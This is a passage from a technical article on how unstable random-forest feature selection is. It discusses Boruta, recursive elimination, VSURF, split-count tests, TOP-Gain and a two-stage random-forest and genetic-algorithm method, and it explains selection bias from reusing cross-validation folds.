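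Quadrupling the number of trees in a forest halves the retraining variation and so doubles d. For a feature at d = 1, this raises d to 2 and cuts disagreement from 27% to 4%. But if a feature's mean is exactly at the cutoff, disagreement stays at 50% no matter how many trees the forest has.

When the number of selected features is fixed, the cutoff varies between runs because it depends on the scores of the competing features. If two features compete for the last place and their mean scores are one standard deviation apart, two runs select different ones 36% of the time. With a fixed minimum score, a feature whose mean is one standard deviation from the minimum is selected in one run but not the other 27% of the time. Lowering all the scores equally, however, doesn't change a top-20 list, though it can empty a list based on a minimum score.

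### When the strongest signal misses the cutoff

A random forest splits importance among correlated features, so a cutoff can remove the strongest signal in the table. If five near-copies share a signal with an importance of 0.50, each scores 0.10, and a cutoff of 0.12 removes all five but keeps an unrelated feature that scores 0.15. More trees will not help. If each copy's score has a standard deviation of 0.005, the copies are already four standard deviations below the cutoff, so practically every run will remove all five.

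Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out the permutation score for a group of m features that all have the same correlation c with one another and the same correlation τ with the outcome. For normally distributed data scaled to a variance of 1,

permutation importance of each feature = 2 × (τ / (1 − c + mc))².

For τ = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the formula gives the following scores. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

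| Features in the group | Score of each feature | Share of the outcome's variance that the group explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.046 | 53% |
| 15 | 0.005 | 54% |

An independent feature that explains only 4% of the variance scores 0.08, so it outranks every member of the group of five.

The formula describes the true relationship, not a fitted forest, but the average scores of fitted forests followed it closely in simulations with equally useful features. The effect is weaker when one feature is better than its copies. In *Random Forests: some methodological insights*, Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau (2008) took the strongest feature in a simulated dataset and added 20 noisy copies, each correlated at 0.9 with the original. The highest score in the group fell only to about a third of its former level, presumably because the original remained the best candidate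 whenever it was available for a split.

### Removing the weakest feature and starting again

Recursive feature elimination reduces dilution by recalculating the scores as the list gets shorter:

1. Train a forest on all the remaining features.
2. Calculate their importance scores.
3. Remove the feature with the lowest score.
4. Repeat until no features remain, then choose the set that gave the best predictions.

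A faster version ranks the features once and removes them in that order. Gregorutti and colleagues show the difference with an example in which two features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, while four independent features have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. By the formula above, each of the correlated pair scores 0.27 and each independent feature 0.72, so a fixed ranking puts the two most informative features fifth and sixth. If the scores are recalculated, one of the pair drops out early and the other's score rises to 0.98, the highest.

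The same step makes the selected set unstable. The two correlated features have equal scores, so which one drops out is random, and two runs will keep different ones about half the time.

Both effects appear in satellite data that Gregorutti and colleagues used to predict soil type from 36 features (nine pixels, each in four spectral bands). Over 100 runs, the top five features gave an error of 13% with recalculated scores and 48% with the fixed ranking. One feature, the central pixel's value in one of the bands, ranked in the top ten in 54 runs with recalculation and in none with the fixed ranking. Two runs with recalculation would therefore differ on this feature 50% of the time, although Gregorutti and colleagues call the recalculated rankings more stable. The fixed ranking was more consistent about this feature because it left out the entire band in every run.

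Recursive elimination also needs a rule for when to stop. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Variants for the Automatic Determination of Optimal Feature Subset in RF-RFE*, looked at 30 recent publications that used the method. Eleven chose the set with the highest accuracy or a certain percentage of it, six fixed the number of features in advance, four used other rules, and nine made no choice. The rule can greatly affect how many features are kept. In an example with 500 genes, the highest accuracy, 82.9%, required nine genes, but one gene was enough to reach 90% of that accuracy.

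Chen, Meng and colleagues then selected genes that predict drug toxicity, using the highest-accuracy rule in each of ten cross-validation folds. The ten lists contained 151 different genes, of which 109 appeared in only one list and only two appeared in more than five. The dataset had 111 drugs, so one extra error lowers the accuracy by about a percentage point even if every drug is in the test data. Gene sets of very different sizes can therefore be nearly tied for the highest accuracy, and a few changed predictions determine which one is selected.

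When there are tens of thousands of features, analysts often begin by discarding most of them. Xia and Yang (2023), in *A model-free feature selection technique of feature screening and random forest*, first score each feature by how much its distribution differs between groups of outcomes. They keep a fixed number of features, set as a multiple of n/log n for n examples (n/log n is about 38 for 200 examples), and run recursive elimination on those. The screening step has no random part, so its result changes only when the data do. Xia and Yang proved that, under certain conditions, the probability that the procedure finds the right set of features approaches 1 as the dataset grows, but this gives little assurance for a study with 100 patients.

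### A threshold from the scores' own variation

Genuer and colleagues proposed a procedure that sets its cutoffs from the data. It begins with a common elimination step:

1. Train 50 forests on the same data and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each feature's permutation score.
2. Sort the features by mean score and plot their standard deviations in that order.
3. Fit a single decision tree to this curve and take its lowest predicted value as the threshold.
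4. Keep the features whose mean score exceeds the threshold.

The threshold comes from standard deviations, but the analyst applies it to means. This makes sense because the scores of useless features vary around zero, and the lowest part of the curve estimates the size of that variation. A feature stays if its mean score exceeds that estimate. Averaging over 50 forests also divides the standard deviation from retraining by about seven, so a feature half a standard deviation from the cutoff in a single run is about 3.5 standard deviations away after averaging.

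The remaining steps depend on the goal. For interpretation, the analyst trains forests on the top feature, the top two, the top three and so on, and picks the smallest set whose out-of-bag error is close to the minimum. For prediction, the analyst goes through that set in order and adds a feature only if it lowers the error by more than a second threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to pulse measurements in *The Assessment of Autonomic Nervous System Activity Based on Photoplethysmography*. They give this threshold as the average absolute change in error over the features that passed the elimination step but not the interpretation step.

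On simulated data with 100 examples and 200 features, six of them relevant, the elimination step kept 33 features, the interpretation set had four and the prediction set had three. Ten repeats gave the same sets. At least 27 irrelevant features passed the first threshold, probably because of chance associations in the data, which averaging over forests cannot remove. The threshold is deliberately loose. In another simulation, in *Gametocytes infectiousness to mosquitoes* (2011), it kept 14 features when only eight were relevant.

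The procedure was less stable on real data. Genuer and colleagues ran it five times on data from a prostate cancer study, which measured the expression of 6,033 genes in 102 people. The prediction sets had six to ten genes, with five in common. Two of the interpretation sets contained the same nine genes, and the other three had 25 genes each, including those nine. The Jaccard index between a nine-gene set and a 25-gene set was therefore 0.36. The ranking had hardly changed, but the error was nearly flat between nine and 25 genes, so small changes in the error moved its minimum.

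### Comparing scores with noise

Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki published in 2010, creates its own useless features for comparison:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every feature to the table, which breaks any link between the copy and the outcome.
2. Train a forest on the real features and the copies together, and note the highest score among the copies.
3. Give a hit to every real feature that scores higher than this.
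4. Reshuffle the copies and repeat. Confirm a feature when it has significantly more hits than chance would give, and reject it when it has significantly fewer.

Features still undecided after the maximum number of rounds remain tentative. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes Boruta's selection as more reproducible in practice than a single pass with a threshold, since a feature has to succeed repeatedly. Boruta also handles dilution well. If the best shuffled copy scores 0.03, Boruta keeps all five features that score 0.10.

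Borderline features remain a problem. Suppose a run has 50 rounds and chance would give a hit half the time, so that 34 hits are significant at the 1% level. A feature that beats the best copy in 60% of rounds reaches 34 hits about 16% of the time, and two runs disagree about it 26% of the time. (This leaves out Boruta's early decisions and its correction for testing many features.)

The forest's settings can affect feature selection more than the seed does. Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, ran Boruta on 10,469 tumours of 33 cancer types, keeping 3,000 candidate genes in each training fold. The recommended tree depth in BorutaPy, the most common Python version, is 3 to 7. With a depth limit of 5, Boruta confirmed 472 genes, compared with 1,659 without a limit. The top 500 genes had a Jaccard index of 0.84 between seeds with the limit and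 0.93 between seeds without it. Between the two settings, the index was only 0.37, or about 270 shared genes.

A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 final groups, fewer than the number of cancer types, so it cannot use the genes that distinguish all of them. The 50-gene lists from shallow trees also predicted less well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.809 compared with 0.889. On a problem with five breast cancer subtypes, where unrestricted trees had a median depth of only 12, the limit made little difference. Chowdhury and Kamal recommend either no depth limit or one above 75% of the depth that unrestricted trees reach.

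They also found that a gene can score higher than noise without being biologically interesting. Within a cancer type, about a third of the candidate genes were correlated with the number of genes detected in the sample, a measure of sample quality. Removing these genes before selection left the accuracy of 1,000-gene lists almost unchanged (0.943 compared with 0.942).

The kind of importance score also affects which features pass the cutoff. *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data* (2026) notes that the original Boruta used permutation importance, while the forests in scikit-learn supply impurity importance. With impurity scores, a useful feature with two categories has to outscore the best shuffled copy of any feature, and that copy may come from a feature with many possible splits.

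### Significance tests and split counts

A permutation test turns each importance score into a p-value. The analyst shuffles the outcome, retrains the forest and records the scores, then repeats this many times. A feature's p-value is the share of shuffles in which it scored at least as high as it did on the real data. Hapfelmeier and Ulm proposed a variant that shuffles one feature at a time instead of the outcome. This variant is slower because each feature needs its own set of forests.

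A p-value of 0.01 is still a cutoff. Suppose a feature's exact p-value is 0.005 and the analyst uses 250 shuffles. The feature passes if at most two shuffles give a higher importance score than the original, which happens 87% of the time, so two analysts with the same original scores would disagree about whether to keep it 23% of the time. Using more shuffles reduces the disagreement but requires training more forests.

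Konukoglu and Ganz (2014), in *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest*, avoid retraining by counting how often the forest splits on each feature. They assume that if no feature is related to the outcome, each of the F features is equally likely to be chosen at any split. The count for one feature then follows a binomial distribution, with one trial per split and a success probability of 1/F. For example, a forest with 500 trees of 20 splits each has 10,000 splits. With 5,000 features, an unrelated feature is chosen for two splits on average and for more than six only 0.45% of the time. An analyst who accepts a false positive rate of 1% would therefore keep features with at least seven splits. Even if no feature is related to the outcome, the analyst should expect to keep about 23.

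In a simulation with 250 examples and 5,000 features, the permutation test took 22 hours and the binomial calculation took about a second. With 100 examples, 2,000 features and a target false positive rate of 1%, the permutation test missed 31% of the relevant features and selecting by split counts missed 21%, while both had false positive rates below 0.5%. When no feature was relevant, the false positive rate of selecting by split counts could exceed the target, reaching 1.5% with 100 examples and 5,000 features.

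The false positive rate also rose with the number of trees. A chance association in the data gives a useless feature slightly more splits than expected, and this excess becomes statistically significant in a larger forest. Adding trees therefore makes the list of selected features more stable but may also add false discoveries.

Vita, by Janitza and colleagues, is another fast test. It takes the features with permutation scores of zero or less, which are probably useless, and mirrors their scores around zero to estimate how high a useless feature can score by chance. The test works best when there are many useless features, as in gene data.

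### Every relevant feature or the smallest sufficient set

Boruta and Vita try to find every feature related to the outcome, while recursive elimination usually looks for the smallest set that predicts well. When features are correlated, the smallest set is less stable because several sets of the same size can predict equally well. If five features carry the same information, a search for all relevant features should return all five every time. The smallest set needs only one of them, and two runs that choose at random will pick the same one 20% of the time. With ten such groups, the two runs would share two of their ten features on average.

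Kursa (2014), in *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods*, compared the two approaches on four gene-expression datasets with 38 to 102 samples. He ran each method on 30 bootstrap samples and counted the genes that the method selected more often than expected by chance, which he called self-consistent. Boruta and RF-ACE look for all relevant features. Like Boruta, RF-ACE uses shuffled copies, but it compares each feature with their average score instead of the highest one. The other two methods were recursive elimination and regularised random forests (RRF), which penalise a tree for splitting on a feature that it has not used before.

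The table gives the average number of genes selected per run and the share that were self-consistent. Boruta and recursive elimination used permutation importance.

| Dataset (genes) | RF-ACE | Boruta | Recursive elimination | RRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (2,000) | 1,354 (0%) | 215 (54%) | 51 (36%) | 16 (9%) |
| Leukaemia (3,051) | 1,946 (20%) | 446 (58%) | 8 (58%) | 4 (0%) |
| Childhood tumours (1,586) | 1,569 (0%) | 808 (50%) | 47 (67%) | 8 (22%) |
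| Prostate (12,533) | 7,779 (17%) | 728 (58%) | 275 (16%) | 19 (6%) |

Kursa, one of Boruta's developers, concluded that Boruta was clearly the best by the number of consistently selected genes. Its share of consistent genes was also steady across datasets, but recursive elimination matched it on one dataset and beat it on another. RF-ACE scored 0% on the childhood tumours partly because of how the measure works. It selected 99% of the genes in each run, so no gene's selection rate could be distinguished from chance. Kursa also took inconsistent selections as a sign of false positives, but a method can be inconsistent without being wrong if it picks a different member of a correlated group each time.

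The methods had nearly the same prediction errors, so the errors could not be used to judge which feature lists were better. Boruta was by far the slowest with random forests, taking about 40 hours per run on the prostate data, compared with 14 hours for recursive elimination.

### Twenty runs on the same data

Kursa's bootstrap samples changed both the data and the seed. Pfeifer, Holzinger and Schimek (2022), in *Robust Random Forest-Based All-Relevant Feature Ranks for Trustworthy AI*, kept the data fixed and ran Boruta, Vita and RRF 20 times each. They used a reduced version of the Madelon data, in which 20 of the 500 features are relevant, and measured the share of relevant features that each run found.

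| Method | Trees | Worst run | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boruta | 100 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Boruta | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Vita | 100 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Vita | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| RRF | 100 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| RRF | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

With 100 trees, the best Boruta run found more than twice as many relevant features as the worst. With 1,000 trees, the runs differed less, but they still differed. The shares are all consistent with 19 relevant features rather than 20, so the count probably left one out. These figures do not directly measure agreement between runs, because two runs that each find half of the relevant features may find different halves. They also leave out false positives.

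Combining the 20 rankings into one raised Boruta's share with 100 trees to between 0.79 and 0.84, depending on how they were combined. Pfeifer and colleagues suggest that combining rankings may help more than adding trees. But they did not test a single run of 2,000 trees, which would take about as much computation as 20 runs of 100. Also, a difference of 0.05 in the table corresponds to a single feature.

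### Counting only the improvements

Forward selection, the reverse of recursive elimination, starts with no features and adds the best one at each step, so its stability depends on how reliably it can compare the candidates. Oh (2026) introduced a criterion for comparing them, TOP-Gain, in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*. For each candidate, the algorithm trains a small forest on the features selected so far plus the candidate. It then measures how much the out-of-bag probability of each example's true class changed when the candidate was added. TOP-Gain is the average change, with decreases counted as zero.

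Suppose a candidate changes the probabilities of four patients by +0.10, +0.02, −0.01 and −0.03. The ordinary average is 0.02, while TOP-Gain sets the decreases to zero and gives (0.10 + 0.02)/4 = 0.03. Oh argues that most candidates do not affect most examples, so the small changes are mainly noise. If the noise is normal with variance σ², setting the decreases to zero reduces its variance to 0.34σ². It also adds a positive amount to every score, but that amount is similar for all candidates and largely cancels in the ranking.

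TOP-Gain's weakness is that it ignores the examples a candidate makes worse, even when the harm is real. If candidate A improves every example by 0.02, while B improves 30% of them by 0.10 and worsens the rest by 0.10, TOP-Gain scores A at 0.02 and B at 0.03, so B is chosen. Oh found little sign of this problem in the benchmarks, but models using other criteria predicted a rare class better when it was outnumbered 20 to 1.

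Oh compared 15 selection methods on 26 public datasets, repeating five-fold cross-validation three times. The table shows six of the methods. Stability is the Nogueira index across folds. VSURF is the software for Genuer and colleagues' procedure.

| Method | AUC | Stability | Total time on one core (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-Gain | 0.869 | 0.514 | 1,075 |
| VSURF | 0.866 | 0.722 | 22,859 |
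| Impurity ranking | 0.862 | 0.853 | 23 |
| Permutation ranking | 0.862 | 0.518 | 701 |
| Recursive elimination | 0.860 | 0.782 | 37 |
| Boruta | 0.845 | 0.833 | 206 |

TOP-Gain had the best average rank for accuracy and the worst for stability. Its AUC was 0.007 higher than that of a plain impurity ranking, but its stability was 0.34 lower, a poor tradeoff for someone who wants to know which features matter. On 24 more datasets, it again predicted best but ranked seventh of 13 in stability.

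The criterion does improve forward selection itself. With everything else the same, stability was 0.514 for TOP-Gain, 0.449 for the ordinary average and 0.265 for out-of-bag accuracy. The advantage over the ordinary average was larger on the second group of datasets when few features were relevant, as Oh had predicted before running the test. Enlarging the small forests from 40 to 160 trees increased stability by another 0.105 and took 2.8 times as much computing time, but did not significantly change AUC.

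Oh evaluated every method at fixed sizes of 5, 10, 15 and 20 features, so the stability figures for Boruta and VSURF apply to their top-ranked features, not to the sets their own cutoffs would select. Those sets can vary more, as the jump from 9 to 25 genes in the prostate data shows.

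## Two-stage selection with a random forest and a genetic algorithm

Recursive elimination and forward selection change the list one feature at a time, so they can miss features that help only in combination. A genetic algorithm searches over whole subsets. It keeps a population of candidate subsets, trains a model on each to see how well it predicts, and makes new candidates by recombining the existing ones and changing them at random. Every extra feature doubles the number of possible subsets, so Ding, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A novel two-stage feature selection method based on random forest*, first discard weak features with a random forest, then search the rest with a genetic algorithm.

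They give instability as one reason for combining methods, since a single method can be "incomplete, unstable, or time-consuming". But their experiments measure accuracy and the number of features kept, not whether the method consistently selects the same features. The accuracy figures also appear to come from the data that guided the search, which would make them too high.

### Stage one: ranking the features

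The forest has 200 trees of depth 3. Ding and colleagues rank the features by impurity importance, rescaled so that all the scores add up to 1. (Their printed formula subtracts the impurities of the two new groups without weighting them by size. A split that takes a node from 0.5 to two groups of 0.32 would then score −0.14, so useful splits would count against a feature. The software presumably used the standard formula.)

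A tree of this depth makes at most seven splits, so the forest makes at most 1,400. That is little more than one split per feature on the widest dataset, which has 1,203 features. Below the top of the ranking, a feature's score therefore depends on one or two splits or is exactly zero, and a new seed will probably reorder many of these features. Shallow trees are also poorly suited to problems with many classes, as Chowdhury and Kamal found with Boruta. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, but two of the datasets have 15 and 24 classes.

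For the next step, the cutoff, Ding and colleagues describe two options, a fixed number of features and a minimum score. They call the second more flexible, but their list of settings includes no value for either. Like any cutoff on forest scores, it can remove a whole group of correlated features because their importance is split among them, and the genetic algorithm cannot restore them.

### Stage two: searching for a subset

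The genetic algorithm writes each candidate subset as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per feature. If the features are a, b, c, d and e, the string 00010 stands for the subset that contains only d. The search has these steps:

1. Create 30 random subsets.
2. Train a logistic regression on each subset and calculate a fitness value from its accuracy and the number of features. Lower values are better.
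3. Draw 30 parents by roulette, which gives fitter subsets a larger chance.
4. Let pairs of parents exchange parts of their strings (crossover), so that the offspring combine features from both.
5. Flip a few digits at random (mutation), which adds or drops features.
6. Pool the 30 parents with the 30 offspring and keep the best 30.
7. Return to step 3, for 200 rounds in all, and report the best subset.

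A full run scores about 6,000 subsets.

Roulette-wheel selection has little influence on the outcome. A subset with fitness f is chosen as a parent with probability proportional to 1/(1 + f). Two subsets with accuracies of 83% and 73% have fitness values of about 0.17 and 0.27, so their probabilities are proportional to 0.85 and 0.79, and the better one becomes a parent only about 8% more often. Nearly all the selection pressure comes from step 6, which Ding and colleagues added to the ordinary genetic algorithm.

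Their other addition makes crossover and mutation adaptive. Subsets that are better than average have a crossover probability of 0.8 and a mutation probability of 0.01. For the others, the algorithm multiplies both probabilities by

(f − best) / (average − best) × (1 + e^(−50 × SD)),

where "best", "average" and SD (the standard deviation) describe the fitness values in the current population. Suppose the best value is 0.15, the average 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.03. A subset with a fitness of 0.25 then gets a factor of 2 × 1.22 = 2.4, so its mutation probability rises to 0.024 and crossover becomes certain. Poor subsets therefore change the most. The second part of the factor approaches 2 as the fitness values become alike, which helps the search escape when the population has settled on one kind of subset.

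### What the fitness function rewards

The function that the algorithm minimises is

fitness = 0.99 × (1 − accuracy) + 0.01 × (features kept / all features).

Keeping every feature incurs a size penalty of 0.01, about the same as the 0.0099 penalty for losing one percentage point of accuracy.

The smallest dataset, Period Changer, has 90 molecules and 1,177 features. One misclassified molecule lowers the accuracy by 1.11 points and worsens the function's value by 0.011, which is more than the whole size penalty. On this dataset, the function therefore ranks models by number of errors and uses the number of features only to break ties. On Glioma, with 839 examples and 23 features, one error has the same effect as adding two or three features.

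Ties are also very common. Accuracy on 90 molecules can take only 91 values, so even if stage one left just 60 features, the roughly 10¹⁸ possible subsets would share at most 5,460 fitness values. Subsets with the same number of errors and the same size get the same score, so when several tie for best, the search returns one of them by chance.

### Results on eight datasets

Ding and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets from the public UCI repository. They compared the two-stage method with its parts, running each randomized method ten times with ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. "Genetic" is an ordinary genetic algorithm, and "improved genetic" is stage two applied to all the features.

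| Dataset (examples, features) | All features | Forest alone | Genetic | Improved genetic | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma (839, 23) | 87.13 | 87.48 | 87.22 | 87.25 | 87.25 |
| Dermatology (366, 33) | 96.72 | 98.33 | 98.76 | 98.90 | 98.90 |
| Audiology (226, 69) | 77.48 | 79.08 | 79.61 | 83.32 | 83.02 |
| Movement Libras (360, 90) | 63.61 | 66.06 | 67.19 | 66.72 | 69.00 |
| Arrhythmia (452, 279) | 69.25 | 71.38 | 72.05 | 74.28 | 73.90 |
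| Darwin (174, 451) | 83.33 | 88.93 | 89.58 | 98.57 | 98.14 |
| Period Changer (90, 1,177) | 61.11 | 75.89 | 74.44 | 82.11 | 83.00 |
| Toxicity (171, 1,203) | 53.27 | 67.72 | 65.24 | 72.68 | 73.73 |

The forest stage adds little accuracy. Averaged over the eight datasets, the improved genetic algorithm reaches 83.0% without it and 83.4% with it. The genetic algorithm alone is slightly more accurate on Audiology, Arrhythmia and Darwin, and the two versions tie on Glioma and Dermatology. The only clear gain is on Movement Libras, where the forest stage adds 2.3 points, or eight examples. On Period Changer the gain is less than one molecule, while the standard deviation between runs is about two.

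Stage one mainly reduces the number of features selected. The two-stage method kept 22% of the features on Arrhythmia, compared with 37% for stage two alone. On the two datasets with the most features, it kept 5% and 6%, compared with 10% and 13%.

Most of the accuracy comes from the changes to the genetic algorithm. The ordinary version averaged 79.3%, about the same as the forest alone. On the three widest datasets it removed only 51% of the features, roughly what a random subset leaves out if each feature has an even chance of inclusion. Its roulette-wheel selection gave all subsets nearly the same chance of being chosen, and no rule kept the best ones, so the search probably wandered at random near its starting point.

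The gains of 22 and 20 points on the two widest datasets look large because logistic regression on all the features did worse there than always giving the most common answer. Both datasets describe molecules that chemists designed to act on a protein of the body's internal clock. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Period Changer* (2022), 27 of the 90 molecules lengthen the clock's period, so always answering "no change" is right 70% of the time. *Toxicity* (Gül and Rahim, 2021) lists 56 toxic molecules among 171, so always answering "non-toxic" is right 67.25% of the time. The two-stage method beat these constant answers by 13 and 6.5 points, or about 12 and 11 molecules.

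Two competing methods, a Fisher score ranking and a penalised regression, both scored 67.25% on Toxicity after removing nearly every feature. Their models presumably classified every molecule as non-toxic. The forest alone scored only slightly higher, at 67.72%.

The comparison with the forest alone is also uneven on these two datasets. Used alone, the forest removed 99% of the features, leaving roughly 12. The two-stage method finished with about 59 features on Period Changer and 72 on Toxicity. Its second stage can only remove features, so its forest must have kept at least that many. The forest used alone therefore had a much stricter cutoff, and part of the gap between the two methods may come from the cutoff instead of the genetic search. A fair test would use the same cutoff for both, or try several for each.

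The selected features also depend on the model that scores them. Ding and colleagues repeated the search with four other classifiers. On Period Changer, the search kept 1% of the features with a support vector machine and 10% with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The main experiment used logistic regression for scoring, so the selected features suit that model. An analyst who plans to explain a forest or a boosted model would want to use that model in stage two.

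### Steady accuracy and steady features

Ding and colleagues report the standard deviation of accuracy over the ten runs, which is often very small and is 0.00 on Glioma and Dermatology. A small deviation does not show that the runs chose the same features, because different subsets can give the same accuracy. On Glioma, the two-stage method reached 87.25% with about four features on average, and recursive elimination reached 87.25% with eight. Differential evolution, another search method, also reached 87.25% in every run, with three or four features.

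*A Tribe Competition-Based Genetic Algorithm for Feature Selection in Pattern Classification* (2017) makes the same substitution. It ran its algorithm 25 times on each of 20 datasets and took the small spread of accuracy as evidence of robustness to the random start. Such figures can hide differences in the selected subsets. *Distributed Genetic Algorithm for Feature Selection* (2024) ran three versions of one algorithm that differed only in how they spread the work over processors. Without properly fixed seeds, they sometimes selected the same subset and sometimes did not.

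Asilian Bidgoli, Rahnamayan and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Computation in Action*, did measure the overlap between subsets selected in different runs of an evolutionary search. A neural network had turned each image of tumour tissue into 1,024 numbers, and the search looked for a few of these that would retrieve other images of the same tumour subtype. Each run evaluated 512,000 subsets. The selected subsets had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.4% on test images, compared with 83.6% for all 1,024 features. But over 31 runs the average Jaccard index between subsets was 0.048, which means that two subsets of about 16 features shared one or two on average.

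They then tried a two-stage remedy similar to Ding and colleagues'. They counted how often ten runs of the first search had picked each feature, kept the 30 most frequent, and searched again among those. The F1 score rose to 89.2%, with about ten features per subset, and the Jaccard index rose to 0.278, nearly six times its previous value.

Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues point out that a smaller pool raises the overlap by itself. The Kuncheva index corrects for this chance overlap. Two random sets of 10 features from a pool of 30 share 3.3 on average, while a Jaccard index of 0.278 corresponds to 4.3 shared features. Calculated roughly from the average subset sizes, the Kuncheva index is about 0.08 for the first search and 0.15 for the second, which suggests that chance-corrected stability doubled but stayed low.

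Taking the most frequent features did not work well either. Lists of the top features by frequency, the same length as the second search's subsets, had an average F1 score of 79.6%. Features that are individually frequent do not necessarily make a good set, perhaps because several carry the same information.

The first stage of Ding and colleagues' method might raise stability in the same way, by shrinking the pool of features. But the forest would have to pass on the same pool each time, and with 200 shallow trees on 1,203 features it probably would not. It is impossible to tell from the published results, which do not compare the selected subsets.

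### Scoring a subset on the folds that chose it

Ten-fold cross-validation gives a fair estimate of accuracy if the test examples in each fold had no part in designing the model. A genetic algorithm violates this condition when it uses accuracy on the same folds as its fitness measure. It keeps the feature subsets that score well on those test examples, so their scores reflect both real quality and luck. The difference between the estimated accuracy and the accuracy on new data is called selection bias.

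*Molecular signatures from omics data* describes an extreme case in which a researcher uses all the samples to pick the 10% of features that differ most between patients and healthy controls, and only then cross-validates the model. The error rate can come out as zero even if the "patient" and "control" labels are random. To prevent this, the researcher has to repeat the selection inside each fold, using only the training samples.

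Ding and colleagues describe one ten-fold cross-validation and no separate test data, so the accuracy in their tables seems to be the accuracy that the search maximised. Their Dermatology result also suggests this. All ten runs of the two-stage method ended at 98.90%, and so did all ten runs of a competing search, the grey wolf optimiser, although the two methods kept different numbers of features (13 and 10 on average). Accuracy on unseen examples would normally vary slightly between subsets, whereas searches that maximise the reported accuracy would be expected to reach the same maximum.

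To see how large the bias could be, suppose a search tries 6,000 subsets on 90 examples, every subset has a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. The best subset will classify about 78 examples correctly, an apparent accuracy of 87%. Subsets in a real search overlap heavily, which gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score, but a genetic algorithm also builds new subsets from the lucky ones. A search of this size on 90 molecules could therefore produce a figure like the 83% on Period Changer without finding anything useful, though the calculation doesn't prove that this happened.

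Lecocke and Hess (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection*, measured the bias on six cancer gene-expression datasets with 50 to 102 samples each. They compared a genetic algorithm with a simple ranking of genes by t-test, using three classifiers. They first cross-validated only the classifier, after selecting genes on all the samples, and then repeated the whole selection inside each fold. The rise in error from the first estimate to the second is the selection bias:

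| Selection method | Selection bias (points) | Error with selection inside the folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by t-test | 3 | 14.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8 | 14.6% |
| Genetic algorithm in two stages | 7.5 | 14.2% |

With selection outside the folds, the genetic algorithm would have appeared to have an error rate of about 7%, compared with 11% for the t-test. This advantage disappeared when selection was done inside the folds. The bias can therefore change which method seems best, because a more powerful search is also better at finding subsets whose estimated error is too low. The second genetic stage made no real difference. For subsets of four or more genes, most of the genes that the genetic algorithm chose were outside the t-test's top 100 on nearly every dataset, yet the two very different gene lists predicted about equally well.

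Cunningham and Loughrey (2005), in *Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Subset Selection*, found that the more subsets a search visits, the more likely it is to end on one that scores well internally but generalises poorly. They addressed this with a genetic algorithm that stops early. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, plot fitness against the number of rounds for seven search methods and treat a faster fall and a lower end point as signs of a better search. Without independent test data, a lower end point could equally mean more overfitting.

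The same problem affects the common finding that a small subset beats the full set of features. Reunanen showed in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* that the peak in accuracy at a small subset may often be an artefact of having no independent test set. The gains in Ding and colleagues' experiments are large where there are few examples per feature and almost absent on Glioma, which has 839 examples and 23 features. Selection bias would produce that pattern, but so would a real benefit, because logistic regression does badly with 1,203 features and 171 examples, and removing most of the features should help.

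Reusing the folds may do more harm in feature selection than in choosing a learning algorithm. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 learning algorithms on 115 real datasets and found that reusing the folds usually led to an algorithm about as good as the one a stricter procedure would pick. But they limit this finding to algorithms with relatively few settings to tune, and they agree that the accuracy estimate itself is biased. Feature selection has one yes-or-no setting per feature, which means 1,203 settings on Toxicity. A study summarised in *RobustModelMaker* found that the inflation in estimated accuracy grows with the number of options searched and is worst with a few hundred examples or fewer. Four of Ding and colleagues' eight datasets have fewer than 230 examples.

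The stricter procedure is nested cross-validation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes an inner loop that makes every choice, including which features to keep, and an outer loop that tests the result on examples the inner loop never used. This removes this source of optimism, but not the problems of an unrepresentative sample or wrong labels.

Zare and Taheri (2026), in *EMG-Hybrid*, apply it to a search with the same fitness weights, 0.99 and 0.01. They divide the data into three outer folds. For each fold, the search uses only the other two thirds of the examples, which it splits again to score subsets. They then measure the final subset's accuracy once, on the third they set aside. Their method switches between exploring widely and refining good subsets, depending on how varied the population still is. With 2,000 evaluations per run, it had a better average accuracy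 rank across 14 datasets than eight other searches of this kind.

The amount of computation is manageable. Ten runs on three outer folds take 60,000 subset evaluations per dataset before tuning, about as many as ten runs of Ding and colleagues' search. The procedure also produces 30 selected subsets per dataset, from which selection stability could be measured. Zare and Taheri report the fitness, accuracy and size of these subsets but not how much they overlap.

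### PPVED and its 500 searches

Gou, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *PPVED*, used a similar combination for a tool that predicts whether changing one amino acid alters the function of a plant protein. They had 12,865 known changes, about half of them harmful to or altering the protein's function, and 1,215 candidate features. Before selecting anything, they set aside a random 20% of the changes for testing. The selection itself had three steps:

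1. Train a random forest on each feature alone, and keep the features with an out-of-bag error of at most 40%. (Guessing would give about 50%.)
2. Run a genetic algorithm 500 times on the remaining features, scoring each subset by the cross-validated performance of a random forest.
3. Take the five best subsets, remove features from each one backwards, and keep the best result, which had 48 features.

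Scoring each feature alone prevents correlated features from diluting each other's scores, but the first step will then reject any feature that helps only in combination with others.

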